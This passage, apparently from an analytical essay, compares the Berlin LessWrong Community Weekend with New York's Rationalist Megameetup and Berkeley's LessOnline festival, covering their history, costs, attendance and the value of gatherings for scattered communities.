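The organisers have not said whether they coordinated these dates. The weekend dropped the accommodation-only ticket from its price list in 2025 and did not restore it in 2026. The summer camp also moved to what its 2025 organisers called "peak summer time", with a limit of a hundred people.

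Locals can now attend both events. The wider gap is less convenient for visitors from abroad, since few can stay in Berlin for a month or two and most would have to travel twice. This doesn't seem to have harmed the conference, which *EAGxBerlin 2026* advertised for more than 600 people.

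## Comparison with gatherings in New York and Berkeley

The two gatherings most like the Berlin weekend are in the United States. The East Coast Rationalist Megameetup, held in New York on a weekend in December, is older and smaller than the Berlin event. LessOnline, a festival for bloggers and their readers held in Berkeley, California, around the start of June, is newer and much larger than Berlin's.

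| | Berlin weekend | New York megameetup | LessOnline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2014 | 2010 or 2011 | 2024 |
| Organisers | unpaid volunteers | part-time organisers | full-time staff |
| Venue | rented youth hostel by a lake | rented hostel in Manhattan (2025 and 2026) | Lighthaven, a campus the organisers own |
| Size in 2025 | 250+ (advertised) | around 100 (advertised) | over 600 (reported afterwards) |
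| Size in 2026 | 250+ (advertised) | due on the weekend of 19 December | no figure |
| Price | €225–275 in 2026, with three nights and all meals | separate tickets for the ceremony, daytime events and a bed | $550 in early 2026 and $675 from 7 April, without a bed |
| Programme | attendees | attendees, plus a ceremony on Saturday | attendees, including invited writers |

The New York figure comes from an invitation, *2025 NYC Secular Solstice and East Coast Rationalist Megameetup*, in which the organisers asked readers to "picture around a hundred people" in a couple of conference rooms. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and LessOnline, gave the Berkeley figure in a fundraising appeal at the end of 2025. That figure was a little higher than the 577 that a prediction market forecast a few months before the event. Lightcone doesn't seem to have published a figure for 2026. In *LessOnline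 2026*, an attendee called nomagicpill described packed session rooms that June but didn't estimate attendance.

### New York

The New York organiser, who writes as Screwtape, pieced together the event's history in *On The Rationalist Megameetup* (2024). As far as he could tell, it began around 2010 or 2011 as a call for LessWrong readers in nearby cities to share cars to New York. The visitors slept on local readers' couches and spent the weekend teaching each other skills.

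A few months later, New Yorkers held the first rationalist Secular Solstice, a winter ceremony of songs and speeches. *Secular Solstice Roundup 2026* (Screwtape, 2026) describes a typical ceremony as beginning with gratitude for inventions such as electric heating, turning to the dangers people still face, and ending with hope. By 2013 the New York ceremony had moved from a living room to a theatre. People travelled a long way to see it and wanted more time together than the theatre allowed, so in 2014 the organisers held a megameetup on the same weekend. They had also held one that April, the month of the first Berlin weekend.

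The megameetup has kept outgrowing its venues, moving from a group house to a shopping mall and then to rented apartments. *2023 East Coast Rationalist Megameetup* (2023) explains that attendees complained about the crowding and said they would pay for more space, while the city was making large Airbnb rentals harder. The organisers tried a hotel in 2023 and filled it. Skyler (2024), writing for the team, said they had filled every venue since 2019. The next hotel also had enough room for the ceremony, and in 2025 the team moved to a hostel with eight-bed rooms.

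Screwtape thought a venue could have any three of four qualities: large, cheap, in New York and with beds. He couldn't give up New York, because people coming for the Solstice would start another gathering near the ceremony. He expected to lose the low price first, though the later move to a hostel suggests that the team kept beds affordable.

Berlin's organisers don't need to be near a ceremony, so they can use a hostel on the edge of the city. They also limit attendance by accepting about two in three applicants. Screwtape had also considered selecting attendees through applications. Reading them would mean more work, but he would no longer have to look for a bigger venue every year.

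His main purposes are to welcome newcomers and to mix people from different cities. He argued that many people who wouldn't drive three hours to spend an evening with nine or ten strangers would do so to spend a weekend with a hundred. Some of them later make the same drive to visit friends they met there, and a few go on to run meetups.

On his first trip to the Solstice, Screwtape stayed in a hostel away from the other guests, ate canned fruit and granola bars, and made no friends. The second time, he slept at the megameetup, which was cheaper than the hostel, and made lots of friends. This explains why he insists on cheap beds in the same building, though one person's story can't show how often this happens.

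He hopes to mix people from cities such as Montreal, Boston and Washington, which are slightly too far from New York for casual visits. Local groups help publicise the event. Kayla told Washington readers about the 2025 event in *DC ACX announcements East Coast Rationalist Megameetup*, and Boston's mailing list carried *NYC Secular Solstice and East Coast Rationalist Megameetup* the year before. Fewer people come from further away. In 2023 the organisers said they usually had a couple of Californians and "a European or two".

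Screwtape would also like the weekend to include more rationality teaching than it usually does. He found that whoever ran the first two megameetups had planned the second as "primarily a social event, with some skill transfer" that would also help isolated rationalists join the community. Berlin's founders had much the same idea in 2014.

### The two regional gatherings that lasted

New York's gathering seems to have prompted similar events elsewhere. Screwtape listed megameetups for Seattle and Vancouver in 2013, and for Upper Canada, Australia and Europe in 2014. Boston also held one. He guessed that the words "East Coast" had encouraged other regions to organise their own, though he called this "wild conjecture". He judged that only New York's and Berlin's gatherings had become lasting annual events and outgrown rented apartments.

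He knew both events first-hand, but his history of the others was less reliable. Until he researched the essay, he hadn't known that his own megameetup existed before 2014, so he could easily have missed a small annual gathering in another country. He also didn't explain why the others had stopped.

The Solstice probably helped New York, since it gave people a reason to travel there every December. Berlin had nothing comparable, so people had to come for the weekend itself. Both events needed new organizers to keep going, however much people enjoyed them, and both found them. The New York event changed hands twice between 2017 and 2019, and a new team took over in Berlin for 2021 when the old one was worn out.

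Screwtape attended the Berlin weekend in 2023 and found it "very familiar at its core", with beds, shared meals and interesting people running workshops. He took many notes on how to improve the New York event and was pleased with the changes he made afterwards.

This is the clearest evidence that the Berlin weekend has influenced a gathering outside Europe. It is hard to say how much, because he didn't list the ideas he borrowed. The biggest change in New York that year was the move to a hotel, and he attributed that to complaints about crowding.

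### What Lightcone can do in Berkeley

LessOnline began with advantages that neither of the older events has had. Lightcone owns Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet (2,800 square metres) in central Berkeley, and had rebuilt much of it for events. Screwtape was fairly sure that at least two people had worked full-time for months on the first festival. The team also built a website for it, which by 2025 combined the schedule with attendee profiles, messages and chat.

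Running LessWrong also helps Lightcone attract well-known writers. In 2024 it invited more than 100 to attend for free, and most accepted. It then sold over 300 tickets. Attendees could meet writers they had been reading for years, including Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays LessWrong formed around. The Berlin weekend usually has one or two keynote speakers, so people go mostly to meet other attendees.

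Although LessOnline has invited writers, anyone can add a session to the schedule, as in Berlin. At the 2025 opening, an organiser advised people to skip the scheduled sessions, saying the best conversations happened in alcoves and around firepits. One attendee only partly agreed, arguing that a talk can bring together people with the same unusual interest and give them something to discuss.

A more noticeable difference in 2026 was how much people talked about AI. nomagicpill met employees of leading AI companies and wrote that a discussion of AI was never more than five feet away. Berlin's organisers list AI safety among many past topics, alongside kung fu and stand-up comedy. However, an attendee's impression and an organiser's list are different kinds of evidence, and AI may well come up more often in conversation in Berlin than on the schedule.

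Screwtape calculated that tickets for both the Berlin and New York weekends in 2023, including beds, would have cost less than admission to LessOnline alone. In 2026, LessOnline's early price of $550 was roughly twice that of a regular Berlin ticket and did not include accommodation. In *LessOnline 2026 improvement ideas*, an attendee suggested arranging cheaper hotel rooms nearby, but noted that this might reduce Lightcone's income from beds at Lighthaven.

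The festival's profit covers only a small part of the cost of running the campus. Lightcone made between $50,000 and $100,000 on the festival in 2025, after just breaking even the year before. Running Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million in mortgage interest. Outside organisations ran almost all the other events there, and even with their payments Lightcone needed around $400,000 in donations to cover the costs. A group that meets for one weekend a year could not sensibly buy a venue like this.

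Paid staff also make the event depend on fundraising. Lightcone warned in the same appeal that it expected to close and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. LessOnline went ahead in June 2026, but the warning shows that a professional team can also be at risk. Berlin's organisers may run out of energy, but they have no salaries or mortgage to pay.

### Testing the "world's largest" claim

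Berlin's organisers had made this claim by April 2024, before the first LessOnline took place. It was reasonable then, because the weekend was going to be far larger than New York's megameetup, with 250 places, although they hadn't yet been filled.

The first LessOnline had over 300 ticket holders and more than half of its 100 invited writers, at least 350 people in total. If 7.5 per cent of them had failed to turn up, as in Berlin in 2015, about 324 would have attended.

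In July 2024, the organisers described their weekend in *Fully booked—LessWrong Community weekend* as the biggest "the World Europe has seen". The phrase makes most sense if they had crossed out "World" and replaced it with "Europe", perhaps as a joking acknowledgement of the new competition.

Even so, the next year's event page, *LessWrong Community Weekend 2025*, repeated the claim, perhaps because the old text was copied. By then it was wrong, since LessOnline drew more than 600 people that year, about 2.4 times the number Berlin advertised.

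Lightcone's figure is also rounded and comes from a text written to attract donors. But 360 people filled in the Berkeley feedback form, more than the 250 guests Berlin advertised.

Excluding LessOnline as a different kind of event would be a weaker defence of the claim than excluding effective altruism conferences. Lightcone calls LessOnline a conference for the blogosphere, and some of the invited writers don't consider themselves rationalists. But people go largely to talk and have fun, and when Lightcone asked about favourite sessions in 2024, the most common answer was a dance party. The Berlin weekend also welcomes people from neighbouring communities, so a strict definition of "rationalist" would reduce its numbers too.

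The Berlin weekend may still be the largest rationalist gathering at which nearly everyone sleeps in the same building, but this is uncertain because nobody seems to have published how many LessOnline guests stay at Lighthaven.

Other gatherings may also rival Berlin's weekend in size. In *Solstice Season 2025* (2025), the organisers expected hundreds of people at the Solstice weekends in New York and Berkeley, including those who came only for the ceremony. Vibecamp, a camp in Maryland that Screwtape considers close to the rationalist community, may also be large. LessOnline is enough to refute the claim that Berlin's weekend is the world's largest, but it has no bearing on whether Berlin's is the largest in Europe. The 2026 wording in *LessWrong Community Weekend 2026 applications are open*, "one of the world's largest", fits the evidence well.

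### Scattered communities and a single hub

How much a gathering matters to the people who attend may depend less on its size than on how often they can otherwise meet. Berkeley is probably home to more rationalists than any other city, according to *Solstice Season 2025*, and Lighthaven was open to visitors throughout December 2025. Someone who lives in Berkeley and misses LessOnline can see many of the same people the following week, while a LessWrong reader in a European city with a tiny meetup, or none, may have to wait a year for a similar chance.

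Travel costs strengthen this argument. In *Secular Solstice Round Up 2024*, the organisers justified attaching a megameetup to the ceremony because many guests had already travelled a long way. A longer stay lets guests have more conversations for the same journey, which matters little to somebody who can walk to the venue.

The three-day AI Safety Europe Retreat, held in Berlin in 2023, offers a useful analogy, though it served a different group. It brought together 67 people who worked on AI safety or wanted to do so, all but one of whom lived in Europe. Magdalena Wache, one of its two organisers, wrote that people in the field were scattered across continental Europe, unlike in the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes Berkeley. She already knew many of them, but they felt like a community to her only after the retreat.

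The participants made an average of 6.7 new contacts they would feel comfortable asking for a small professional favour. Four months later, 36 of the 67 participants answered another survey. Twenty-six mentioned useful connections from the retreat, and seven had started research collaborations with people they met there. Even if none of the non-respondents benefited, those 26 make up almost two in five participants.

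These data on lasting contacts are better than any published about the Berlin weekend. They don't show that distance made the retreat more valuable, because nobody ran the same survey after a similar retreat in the Bay Area. The retreat's participants also shared a profession and had time set aside for one-to-one conversations. People who come to Wannsee for board games and night swimming may make just as many friends, but fewer of them are likely to start a research project together.

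LessOnline's attendance complicates the argument, because half of those who came in 2024 were from California. Many of them could presumably have met at other times of the year, but they wanted to spend a weekend together. The other half travelled from further away, so the festival in the hub also serves people who live far from one.

The argument is therefore plausible for an isolated reader but weaker for the weekend as a whole, because some guests live in Berlin and can go to rationalist meetups there throughout the year. The organisers in Berlin and Berkeley could test it by asking guests how many of the people they talked to at the event were people they would have seen that year anyway.
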